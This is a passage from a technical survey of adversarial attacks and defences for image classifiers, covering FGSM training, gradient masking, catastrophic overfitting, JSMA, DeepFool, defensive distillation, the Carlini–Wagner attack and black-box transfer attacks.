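The network seemed almost immune to the one-step attack it had trained on. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy under that attack was 74.5%, compared with 27.2% for an ordinarily trained network, and the training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than one percentage point. But the iterative least-likely-class attack reduced its accuracy to 3.0% at the same budget, barely better than the ordinary network's 1.8%. Against BIM, its accuracy was 23.5%, slightly below the ordinary network's 26.4%.

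Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. They suspected that they needed a much larger network. But iterative examples transferred poorly between networks, so they concluded that one-step training gave indirect protection against black-box attackers.

### Label leaking

A network trained and tested with FGSM did better on attacked images than on unaltered ones, although an attack should not make classification easier. At a budget of 8/255, it classified 88.7% of FGSM images correctly but only 76.6% of unaltered images.

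FGSM uses the true label y to compute the gradient, so the pattern it adds to the image depends on that label. Because a single step is a simple and predictable transformation, the network can learn to recognise the pattern and recover the label from it. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. They counted a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it.

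The effect disappeared with the attack that steps towards the least likely class, which does not use the true label. A network trained and tested with that attack scored 77.3% on unaltered images and 73.4% on attacked ones. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their output is harder to predict. Kurakin and colleagues advised researchers to compute the gradient for the network's predicted label instead of the true one. They then re-examined the MNIST network of 2014 and found that it had leaked 79 labels in 10,000 test images, too few to notice beside the errors the attack caused.

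### How training can weaken the attack

Removing the true label from the attack did not make the ImageNet network robust to iterative attacks, so label leaking could not be the only cause. Tramèr and colleagues traced the remaining weakness to the training objective. One-step adversarial training minimises the loss at the single point the attack finds. That loss can be low because no permitted change fools the network, which is the intended result, or because the attack found a poor perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum. Training can reach it because the attack uses the gradients of the network being trained, and training can change those gradients until the attack stops working.

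Suppose the loss falls slightly as one pixel gets brighter, then climbs steeply as the pixel brightens a little more. The gradient at the original image is negative for that pixel, so FGSM darkens it by the full budget and misses the high loss on the bright side. A network whose loss has many such dips around its training images can score well against FGSM while remaining as vulnerable as before.

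This is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the model's gradients no longer guide an attacker to them. It can occur without the gradients vanishing. In the adversarially trained Inception v3, the gradients were larger on average than in the ordinary network, with a norm of 0.17 compared with 0.10, but they pointed in unhelpful directions. After adversarial training, the one-step attack reached only 7% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached, down from 19%, and the cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

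Transferred examples revealed the fault without any need to inspect the gradients. At a budget of 16/256, a one-step attack using the trained network's own weights raised its error rate only from 22.0% on unaltered images to 26.6%. Examples made on Inception v4, an undefended network, raised it to 36.3%. An attacker with the weights could have used the same examples, so the white-box attack was failing to find changes that worked. The MNIST network of 2014 had shown a smaller gap of the same kind, with an error rate of 19.6% on transferred examples and 17.9% on examples made with its own weights.

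Examples made on the adversarially trained network were also weak against other networks, which supports the same conclusion. They gave Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for examples made on the ordinary Inception v3. If the trained network had only learned to resist strong perturbations, its gradients should still have produced perturbations that harmed undefended networks.

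### A random step first

If the wrinkles lie close to the original image, an attacker can escape them by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built this into an attack called R+FGSM, which spends part of the budget, α, on a random step and the rest on a gradient step:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise), then x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)).

With α at half the budget and the least likely class as the target, adding the random step raised the adversarially trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, still with only one gradient. An attack that took two gradient steps reached 58.3%. Near the original image, this network's gradient was a worse attack direction than a random one. The random step also raised the ordinary Inception v3's error rate, from 69.6% to 80.0%, so even normal training leaves the loss surface somewhat rough near the data.

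Training on the stronger attack did not solve the problem. An MNIST network trained on R+FGSM examples classified more than 90% of them correctly, but only 18.0% of examples made with 20 steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues had more success with ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of its examples from other, fixed networks whose gradients the training cannot alter. The other remedy was to train on a multi-step attack, as Mądry and colleagues did in 2017, but this took several times as much computation.

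### Catastrophic overfitting

That computational burden led researchers back to one-step training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, reported that a small change to FGSM training made it nearly as good as PGD training. They started each perturbation at a random point within the budget, took one gradient step, and clipped the result to the budget. R+FGSM had started only from the corners of a box half that size. On MNIST, R+FGSM training gave a robust accuracy of 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36 points over ten runs, which means some runs worked and others failed completely. The new version gave 86.21%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

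The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, tested with 50 steps of PGD and ten random restarts.

| Training method | Step size α | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
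| PGD with seven steps | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

They trained a network to 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes. Much of the speedup came from general techniques for faster training, such as lower-precision arithmetic, which also cut the time for PGD training from more than 80 hours to about 17 minutes.

The zeros in the table come from what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. For many epochs, or passes through the training data, FGSM training produces a reasonably robust network. Then, within an epoch or two, accuracy under PGD falls to 0% while the network still withstands FGSM. Training uses only FGSM examples, so the failure doesn't show up there. Wong and colleagues suggested testing one batch with five steps of PGD after each epoch and stopping when accuracy drops. With this check, FGSM training without a random start reached a robust accuracy of 38.86%.

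### What the random start does

Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helped by varying the size of the pixel changes. Plain FGSM moves almost every pixel up or down by exactly ε, so a network might learn to resist only changes of that size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by training with PGD but extending every pixel change to the full ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the variety was not needed.

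Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. The random start and the gradient step partly cancel, and clipping shortens the result further. At ε = 8/255, with the step size that Wong and colleagues recommended, the perturbation has about the same L2 length as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion reduced the plain FGSM step to 7/255, without a random start, they got 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start. Both figures come from runs that they stopped early.

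A random start therefore only postpones the failure. In their tests it raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. Training with a random start can also collapse if it runs longer. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the success of FGSM training with a random start to recovery from small collapses. In its experiment, FGSM training without a random start stayed robust as long as a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse.

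During one collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. At the same time, the gradient at an image stopped resembling the gradients at random points nearby. This is the degenerate minimum described in 2017, observed as it formed. The collapsed network was highly nonlinear around its images, yet PGD fooled it every time, which is evidence against linearity as a full explanation of adversarial examples. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty during training when the gradients at nearby points point in different directions. It prevented the collapse at larger perturbation budgets, but the extra gradients require much more computation.

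### One-step training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have tried many other remedies, which *SORA* (2026) groups by strategy, such as adding more noise or adapting the step size during training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty fast methods using the same networks and training schedule, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best multi-step training reached 50.49% in 7,027 seconds, while a one-step method called LIET reached 49.99% in 2,605 seconds. LIET removes label information during training, which recalls the label leaking of 2016.

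Other methods remained unreliable. One averaged 32.46% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Another, NuAT, matched multi-step training on CIFAR-10 but scored only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where multi-step training reached 26.90%. The benchmark also understates collapses, because it evaluates the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images during training. Even plain FGSM training scores 37.28% on CIFAR-10 by this rule.

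*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features it used for several classes at once. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network has learned to associate a trigger pattern with an answer. On this view, the one-step perturbation becomes the trigger.

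Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches as its robustness collapsed. Between two saved copies, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69 to 77% of the robustness, so minimising that loss does little to move the weights back.

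Pan's remedy is to replace the weights with their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. Pan added this rule to a one-step method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. All four runs with the rule avoided collapse and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as multi-step training. This is weak evidence, since Pan calculates that it is compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The rule also fails for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too.

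Like the early stopping of 2020, this remedy depends on a multi-step attack strong enough to reveal that one-step training has failed. After the collapse, accuracy under a weak three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, even though a ten-step attack broke the network.

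## 2015 to 2017: searching for the smallest change that fools a network

The L-BFGS attack of 2013 searched for the smallest change to an input that would alter the network's label, but it was slow and often found a larger change than necessary. Three attacks from 2015 and 2016 improved on this search. The most thorough, by Carlini and Wagner, defeated defensive distillation, which had reduced an earlier attack's success rate from about 95% to 0.5%.

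### Changing a few pixels

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) to change as few pixels as possible. It is a targeted attack. For a target class t, it computes two numbers for each pixel i:

aᵢ = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ and bᵢ = Σ ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ, summed over all classes j other than t.

For each pixel, a is the rate at which the target's logit rises as the pixel gets brighter, and b is the same rate for the sum of all the other logits. The Jacobian is the full table of derivatives of each logit with respect to each pixel. If a is positive and b is negative, brightening the pixel helps the attacker, and the pixel's score is a × |b|. Otherwise, its score is zero.

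Few pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pixels in pairs, adding the two a values together and the two b values together. In an example from the paper, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, for a score of about 26.6. The attack sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes the derivatives and repeats. It stops when the network predicts the target class or when the attack has changed 112 of an MNIST digit's 784 pixels.

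In 270,000 attempts on MNIST, JSMA succeeded 97.1% of the time, and its successful attacks changed an average of 32 pixels. A version that darkened pixels succeeded only 64.7% of the time. Bright specks on a digit are easy to see but rarely hide which digit it is. In an online study, participants correctly named 95.3% of unaltered digits and about 90% of altered digits that had no more than 14.29% of their pixels changed.

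The search over pairs makes JSMA impractical for large images. Carlini and Wagner calculate that a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels would require about 2³⁶ (69 billion) operations at every step.

### Stepping to the nearest boundary

DeepFool, an untargeted attack from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looks for the smallest change in the L2 norm. It starts from a case with an exact answer. A linear model with two classes computes f(x) = w·x + b and chooses the class by the sign of f. The boundary, where f is zero, is flat, and the shortest way to reach it is to move along w:

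r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖².

Suppose w = (3, 4), b = −2 and the image has two pixels, (0.4, 0.5). Then f = 1.2 + 2 − 2 = 1.2, and ‖w‖² = 25. The smallest change is −(1.2/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.144, −0.192), which has an L2 norm of 0.24. The new image, (0.256, 0.308), has f = 0, so it is on the boundary. DeepFool multiplies the change by 1.02 to cross the boundary, which makes f = −0.024 and changes the label.

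A deep network's boundaries curve, so DeepFool treats them as flat near the current image and corrects itself as it moves:

1. For every other class, compute the gap between its logit and the original class's logit, and the gradient of that gap.
2. Divide the size of the gap by the length of its gradient, which estimates the distance to the boundary with that class.
3. Step to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
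4. Repeat from the new point until the label changes.

The method usually took fewer than three rounds. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that it is greedy and may miss the smallest change. The table gives the average ratio of the change's L2 norm to the image's, with the time per image in brackets.

| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS attack | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20 (110 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) | 1.0 (20 ms) |
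| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) | 0.12 (180 ms) |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019 (800 ms) | – | 0.047 (80 ms) |

DeepFool found changes as small as those of the L-BFGS attack, or smaller, in a small fraction of the time. The comparison with FGSM is less fair, because FGSM is designed for the L-infinity norm and used a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool and FGSM in the L-infinity norm, FGSM's changes were only about two to three times larger than DeepFool's.

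Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that a crude attack such as FGSM could mislead researchers about how well a defence works. They trained networks for five more epochs on adversarial images alone. Training on DeepFool's images increased the change needed to fool the MNIST networks by about 50%, whereas training on FGSM's images could make a network easier to fool. They suggested that FGSM's larger changes sometimes turned one digit into another. Measuring robustness with FGSM instead of DeepFool exaggerated the benefit of training and missed an initial loss of robustness.

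### One change for most images

DeepFool computes a new perturbation for every image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) used it to build a single perturbation, v, that fools a network on most images. The algorithm starts with v at zero and goes through a set of training images. If adding v does not change an image's label, DeepFool finds the smallest further change that does. The algorithm adds this change to v and projects v back within the size limit. It repeats its passes through the images until v changes the labels of a chosen share of them.

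The perturbations, computed from 10,000 training images with an L-infinity budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, changed the predicted labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, depending on which of six networks they targeted. These rates include label changes on images the network had already misclassified. Even a perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. The attacker needs the network's gradients to compute the perturbation, but can then add it to any new image without further computation. A perturbation made for VGG-19 also changed at least 53% of the labels on each of the other five networks.

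On CaffeNet, another of the networks, a universal perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000 changed 85% of the labels, while a random one of the same size changed only 10%. To explain the difference, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the directions of the shortest paths from many images to the decision boundary. Most of these directions lay close to a space with far fewer dimensions than the images. A random perturbation within the 100 main dimensions of that space changed 38% of the labels on new images. The boundaries around different photographs therefore run partly parallel, so one perturbation can move many images across them.

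Training on universal perturbations gave little protection. After five more epochs of training with ten of these perturbations mixed into the images, a new one still changed 76.2% of the labels given by the VGG-F network, down from 93.7%. After a second round of this training, the rate was 80.0%.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation is a way to train one network on the probabilities that another network produces. Its original purpose was to copy a large network into a smaller one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the method as a defence. They divided the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax function:

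Fᵢ(x) = e^(Zᵢ(x)/T) / Σ e^(Zⱼ(x)/T).

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. At T = 100, for example, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give three probabilities close to one third. The defender trains the first network at a high temperature, then uses its probabilities as labels to train the second, also at that temperature. A blurred 7 might be labelled "60% seven, 40% one". Papernot and colleagues expected such labels to discourage overconfidence and make the second network less sensitive to small changes. To classify new images, the defender sets T back to 1.

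At a temperature of T = 100, JSMA's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at any temperature tested. The gradients that the attack relied on shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰. Their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network.

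Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother network and wrote that their defence would not start an arms race, because it was unclear how an attacker could adapt to it. But they had tested only JSMA and acknowledged that other attacks might still work.

### Large logits and vanishing gradients

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found a simpler reason for the tiny gradients. During training at T = 100, the softmax function receives the logits divided by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. When the defender sets T back to 1, the softmax receives these larger logits undivided. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary MNIST network and 482 for a distilled one.

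If the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 200, 100 and 0, the second class's probability falls from 0.24 to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Raising its logit by 10 increases the probability only to about 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰. The softmax function is saturated, meaning that its output barely responds to its input. In most cases, the 32-bit arithmetic used for neural networks rounds these probabilities and their gradients to zero. But the largest logit is still the largest, so multiplying the logits does not move the boundary between any two classes. The adversarial examples remain where they were, and the defence is a case of gradient masking.

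JSMA originally used logits, but Papernot and colleagues switched to probabilities when they attacked distilled networks. The original version also fails on these networks, but for a different reason. It gives all logit changes equal weight, so it may reject a useful pixel because brightening it also raises the logit of a class the network has no chance of predicting. Larger logits make this problem worse.

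Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by T before the softmax and slightly changing the scoring rule. It then succeeded 96.4% of the time on distilled MNIST networks, changing an average of 36 pixels. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time with 45 pixels. Distillation had not made the network stronger, though the higher success rate does not show that it made the network weaker, because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

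FGSM did not recover when they divided the logits in the same way, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

This repair depended on knowing the temperature. Carlini and Wagner then built a more general attack, often called C&W, which does not use the softmax function at all. Its L2 version tries to

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ),

where f measures how far the network is from predicting the target class t:

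f(x′) = max(largest other logit − Zₜ(x′), −κ).

If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the target is the third class, f is 2. The attack lowers f by raising the target's logit or lowering the highest of the others. The constant κ (kappa) sets how confident the error must be. At κ = 0, f stops falling once the target's logit equals the highest of the others, so further optimisation mainly makes the change smaller. At κ = 5, f keeps falling until the target's logit is 5 higher than any other. A larger κ therefore requires a larger change.

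To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner replace each one with a function of a new variable w:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so any value of w gives a valid pixel. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 2 gives about 0.98. The optimiser can then change w freely without clipping the image after each step.

In the L-BFGS attack, the constant c multiplied the size of the change. Here it multiplies the loss, so a small c favours small changes. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but the changes became larger than necessary. The attack therefore looks for the smallest c that works:

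1. Choose a value of c and run up to 10,000 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser.
2. If the result has the target label, try a smaller c. If it doesn't, try a larger one.
3. Repeat this binary search 20 times and keep the closest adversarial example found.

The attack can also start from several random points near the original image to avoid getting stuck at a poor solution. Finally, it rounds each pixel to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store. Some changes are so small that rounding undoes the attack, in which case it adjusts single pixels until the image fools the network again.

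### Which loss to use

Carlini and Wagner chose this f after comparing seven objectives on 1,000 MNIST attacks. The table gives the results for random targets with the tanh method. The average covers only successful attacks, so objectives that often fail can look better than they are.

| Objective | Average L2 change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% |
| Gap between probabilities | 3.22 | 44% |
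| Smoothed gap between probabilities | 3.47 | 44% |
| Target's probability below 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% |
| Logarithm of target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| Gap between logits | 3.47 | 100% |
| Smoothed gap between logits | 3.53 | 100% |

In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, cross-entropy, the usual objective, succeeded every time, with changes about 25% larger than those found with the logit gap. The three objectives based on raw probabilities did much worse. They failed on about half of the images or, with other ways of keeping pixels in range, needed changes several times larger. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless write that cross-entropy was the worst objective, and that the best and worst differed about threefold in quality.

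Carlini and Wagner attribute the weaker objectives' poor results to the balance between the two terms, the size of the change and the objective weighted by c. As an image moves in a straight line towards an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost steadily, but its probability stays near zero and then climbs steeply. For one of the weaker objectives, the gradient was about one millionth at the original image and one half at the adversarial example. The attack therefore needs an enormous c to start moving, and as the gradient grows, the same c outweighs the penalty on the size of the change. With the logit gap as the objective, one value of c can work along the whole path.

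The tanh method mattered much less. With the logit gap, clipping the pixels after every step gave an average change of 3.41, slightly smaller than the 3.47 with tanh.

Cross-entropy is therefore a reasonable objective against an ordinary network but can fail completely against a saturated one. When Carlini and Wagner used L-BFGS with their logit-based objective, it no longer failed on distilled networks, so the earlier failures came from the objective rather than the optimiser.

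### The L0 and L-infinity versions

Counting changed pixels gives the optimiser no useful gradient, so the L0 version of C&W runs the L2 attack, estimates how much each pixel's change contributed to the result, and permanently restores the least useful pixel to its original value. It repeats this on the remaining pixels until the attack fails. JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds them. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, the L0 version of C&W changed an average of 13 pixels, compared with 58 colour values for JSMA using logits. It was also the first published attack to make targeted L0 changes on ImageNet, where it altered an average of 410 pixels.

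The L-infinity norm causes a different problem. It depends only on the largest change, so the optimiser shrinks one change while another grows, and then the two swap. The L-infinity version of the attack penalises every change above a threshold τ. Whenever all the changes fall below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues. On ImageNet, the largest change averaged 0.006 for a random target and 0.01 for the least likely class, which is between one and three steps on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values.

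The C&W attack improved on earlier attacks more in the L2 norm than in the L-infinity norm. Its L2 changes on ImageNet averaged 0.32 for the easiest target, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. In the L-infinity norm, the basic iterative method did almost as well as C&W, with an average change on CIFAR-10 of 0.014 for random targets, compared with 0.013 for C&W.

### The end of defensive distillation

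All three versions succeeded on every image against distilled networks trained at T = 100. For a random target, the average L2 change was larger on distilled networks than on ordinary ones, at 2.2 versus 1.76 on MNIST and 0.60 versus 0.33 on CIFAR-10. Distillation may have made the attacks somewhat harder, but the changes remained small. Raising the temperature did not help the defence. Its correlation with the size of the change was only −0.05 between T = 1 and T = 100, although JSMA's success rate fell steeply over the same range.

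Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tried them on a distilled one, and at κ = 40 almost all worked. For transfer between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough. They recommended that anyone proposing a defence test it with both a strong direct attack and high-confidence adversarial examples made on an undefended network.

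The attack's main drawback was the amount of computation it needed. Twenty rounds of 10,000 steps mean up to 200,000 gradients for one image, whereas FGSM needs one. Most of these steps were a precaution, since Adam came within 5% of its best result after 1,000 steps in 92% of cases. Even so, the L2 and L-infinity versions were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks. That was fast enough for an attacker who had a few minutes for each image, but far too slow for generating new examples throughout training.

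### Faster attacks

Much of C&W's computation goes into the search for c. DDN, an attack from *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), doesn't use this constant. At each step, it moves a fixed distance along the gradient, then rescales the whole change to the current radius around the original image. The radius shrinks by a small factor if the result fools the network and grows if it doesn't, so the search moves back and forth across the decision boundary. DDN keeps the smallest successful change it finds.

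On MNIST, DDN took 100 steps to come within 5% of the average L2 change that C&W reached in 54,007 steps. According to the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, DDN placed first among untargeted attacks in the 2018 NeurIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge. DDN uses cross-entropy, but it scales every gradient to the same length, so a small gradient does not slow it down. Scaling would not help if the gradient had been rounded to zero, as in a distilled network.

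The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) of 2020 returns to DeepFool's idea of treating the boundary as flat. Each step also pulls the search back towards the original image, so that it can keep finding smaller changes after the first error. FAB later became one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) of 2021 adjusts its radius as DDN does, but works in the L0, L1 and L-infinity norms as well as L2. (The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes.)

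### Comparing the attacks on equal terms

New attacks usually outperform older ones in the papers that introduce them, partly because each paper chooses its own networks and step limits. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. They allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. For each image, they recorded the smallest successful change that any attack found. An attack that always matched this best result would score 100%.

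DDN ranked first in the L2 norm on both datasets, though it tied at 92.9% on CIFAR-10 with APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. FMN scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10. In the L0 norm, a newer attack called σ-zero scored 98.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with FMN's 85.3%, and 99.8% on ImageNet. Some of the benchmark's authors also designed σ-zero.

The older attacks did badly on CIFAR-10. DeepFool's best-known implementations scored 40.6% or less in the L2 norm, close to the 37.9% of a single gradient step. The L-infinity version of C&W scored 62.5%. C&W's usual settings allow 10,000 steps for each value of c, but Cinà and colleagues fit the whole search into 2,000 passes. The result therefore shows that C&W is inefficient, but not that it finds poor solutions when given enough time.

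Attacks designed for a fixed budget led the L-infinity ranking on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues ran them at a series of budgets to find the smallest one that worked. Two forms of APGD scored 97.6% and 97.5%, and even the basic iterative method of 2016 scored 94.6%. No attack matched the best result on every image in any norm, so a researcher who wants the smallest change does better to run several attacks.

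The choice of loss also remained important. On ImageNet, the original code for APGD scored 36.2% in the L2 norm and 39.1% in the L-infinity norm, while another library's version scored 95.9% and 97.0%. The original used cross-entropy, while the other used the ratio of two gaps between logits, which stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. On CIFAR-10, the two versions performed about equally.

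## 2016 to 2017: attacking a model through a copy

A company that sells predictions online does not give users its model's gradients. In 2016, researchers showed that attackers did not need them. An attacker can train a copy of the model on its outputs, or take a public network for the same task, and create adversarial examples for that network that can also fool the original model. The success of these transfer attacks led researchers to ask why separately trained models make the same mistakes, and they still disagree about the answer.

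### Training a copy from labels

Biggio and colleagues had trained surrogates on data similar to the target's, but an attacker may not have a large dataset. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, started with about 100 images and used the target to label them. The attack has six steps:

1. Collect a small seed set, such as ten images of each digit.
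2. Choose a type of network that suits the task.
3. Send the images to the target and record the predicted labels.
4. Train the surrogate on these labels.
5. From each image x, make a new image, x + λ · sign(∇F_c(x)), where c is the target's label for x and F_c is the surrogate's output for that class. Add the new images to the set and return to step 3.
6. After several rounds, run an ordinary white-box attack on the surrogate and send the results to the target.

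The gradient in step 5 is one row of the Jacobian that JSMA also uses. It gives directions in which the surrogate's output changes quickly, and extra labels along those directions are the most useful for matching the target's decision boundary. When Papernot and colleagues used Gaussian noise to choose new points instead, the surrogates failed to learn.

Each round doubles the set, so 100 seed images become 6,400 after six rounds. To save queries, the attacker can extend only a random selection of images after the first few rounds. In one setting, this cut the queries for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600. Reversing the sign of λ every few rounds made the surrogate match the target model more closely.

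### MetaMind, Amazon and Google

For their main test, Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST images to MetaMind, an online service that trained a network automatically and returned only its labels. They attacked this network with FGSM at ε = 0.3 and fooled it 84.24% of the time, using 150 images from the MNIST test set as seeds for the surrogate's training data. They then repeated the attack with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad as the seeds. The resulting surrogate classified only 67.00% of MNIST digits correctly, but its adversarial examples still fooled the target 78.72% of the time, which showed that the surrogate did not need to be accurate for the attack to work.

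The table gives the misclassification rates for models hosted by Amazon and Google, with either a neural network or logistic regression (a linear classifier) as the surrogate. The attacks with 2,000 queries used both refinements.

| Queries | Amazon, network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
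| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These were easier targets than the company names suggest. Papernot and colleagues had used the services to train all three models themselves to read MNIST digits. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was also a form of logistic regression. As *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out, the Google service was not Cloud Vision, the ready-made classifier that Google trains on its own data. The rates also include digits that the models misread without any attack, about 8% for Amazon and Google.

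The attack also got around gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15, then attacked it with ε = 0.3. Of the examples made with the network's own gradients, 10.12% fooled it, while 38.54% of those made on a surrogate did. Training at ε = 0.3 reduced the surrogate attack's success rate to 1.31%, but they tested this defence only with a one-step attack.

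The attack can work when the two models are of different kinds. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) used a logistic regression model for MNIST to make examples that fooled an SVM 91.43% of the time and a decision tree 87.42% of the time. A neural network was harder to fool, misclassifying at most 38.27% of the examples made on other kinds of model.

### Transfer between ImageNet networks

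Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested transfer on five public ImageNet networks without querying the target. They chose 100 photographs that every network classified correctly and attacked them with 100 steps of the Adam optimiser. Untargeted examples transferred easily, but targeted examples almost never made a second network give the chosen wrong label. When they did fool the second network, it usually gave a different wrong label.

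Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. For a targeted attack on k networks, they therefore tried to

minimise −log(α₁F₁(x′) + α₂F₂(x′) + … + αₖFₖ(x′)),

where each F is one network's probability for the target class and the weights α add up to 1. They attacked four networks at a time with equal weights and tested the result on the fifth. In the table, the "best single" columns give the highest rate from any one of the other four networks.

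| Network attacked | Untargeted, best single | Untargeted, four together | Targeted, best single | Targeted, four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81% | 100% | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 87% | 99% | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 98% | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 81% | 94% | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

The changes were large, with a root mean square of about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale for single networks, 17 for untargeted attacks on four networks and 30 for targeted ones. Allowing larger changes in the single-network attacks did not improve targeted transfer, so the size of the changes does not explain the gain.

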